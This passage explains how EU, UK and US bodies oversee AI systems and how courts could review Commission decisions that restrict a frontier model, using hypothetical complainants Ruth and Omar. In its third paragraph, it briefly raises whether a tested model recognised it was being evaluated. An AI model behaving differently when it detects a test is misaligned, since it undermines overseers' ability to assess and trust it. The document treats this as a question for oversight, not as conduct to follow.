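| Data protection authorities in the EU and Britain | Premises, equipment and information about how an organisation handles personal data | They cannot pursue dangers unrelated to personal data |
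| US Government Accountability Office and agencies' inspectors general | Government programmes, including those that use AI | They can report faults but not overturn decisions, and Caputo thinks they need more technical capacity |

Ruth should start with the data protection authority, because it has to handle her complaint. In a second 2023 ruling involving SCHUFA, the CJEU held that national courts must fully review an authority's binding decision on such a complaint. The Commission could investigate Omar's worry, but the AI Act does not give him a right to make it do so.

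If the Commission restricts a model, the vendor can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which can also cancel or change a fine. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have reviewed a use of these powers, but judges would have a precedent for technical disputes in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case. The CJEU held that courts must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusions, even in complex economic assessments.

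Under this standard, judges could ask which version of a frontier model the Commission tested, with what prompts and settings, and how many times. They could ask for all the results, including tests in which the model did nothing dangerous. They should also ask how the Commission checked whether the model had recognised that it was being tested, and whether the Commission's experts had ties to the vendor or a competitor. Some test prompts would be dangerous to publish, so the court might need to review those in private. None of these questions would require the judges to interpret the model's weights.

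A decision not to investigate is much harder to challenge in court. EU law rarely lets a private person sue an institution for failing to act unless the decision it failed to make would have directly concerned them, so Omar would almost certainly lack standing. He could complain to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission handled his concerns, but the Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.
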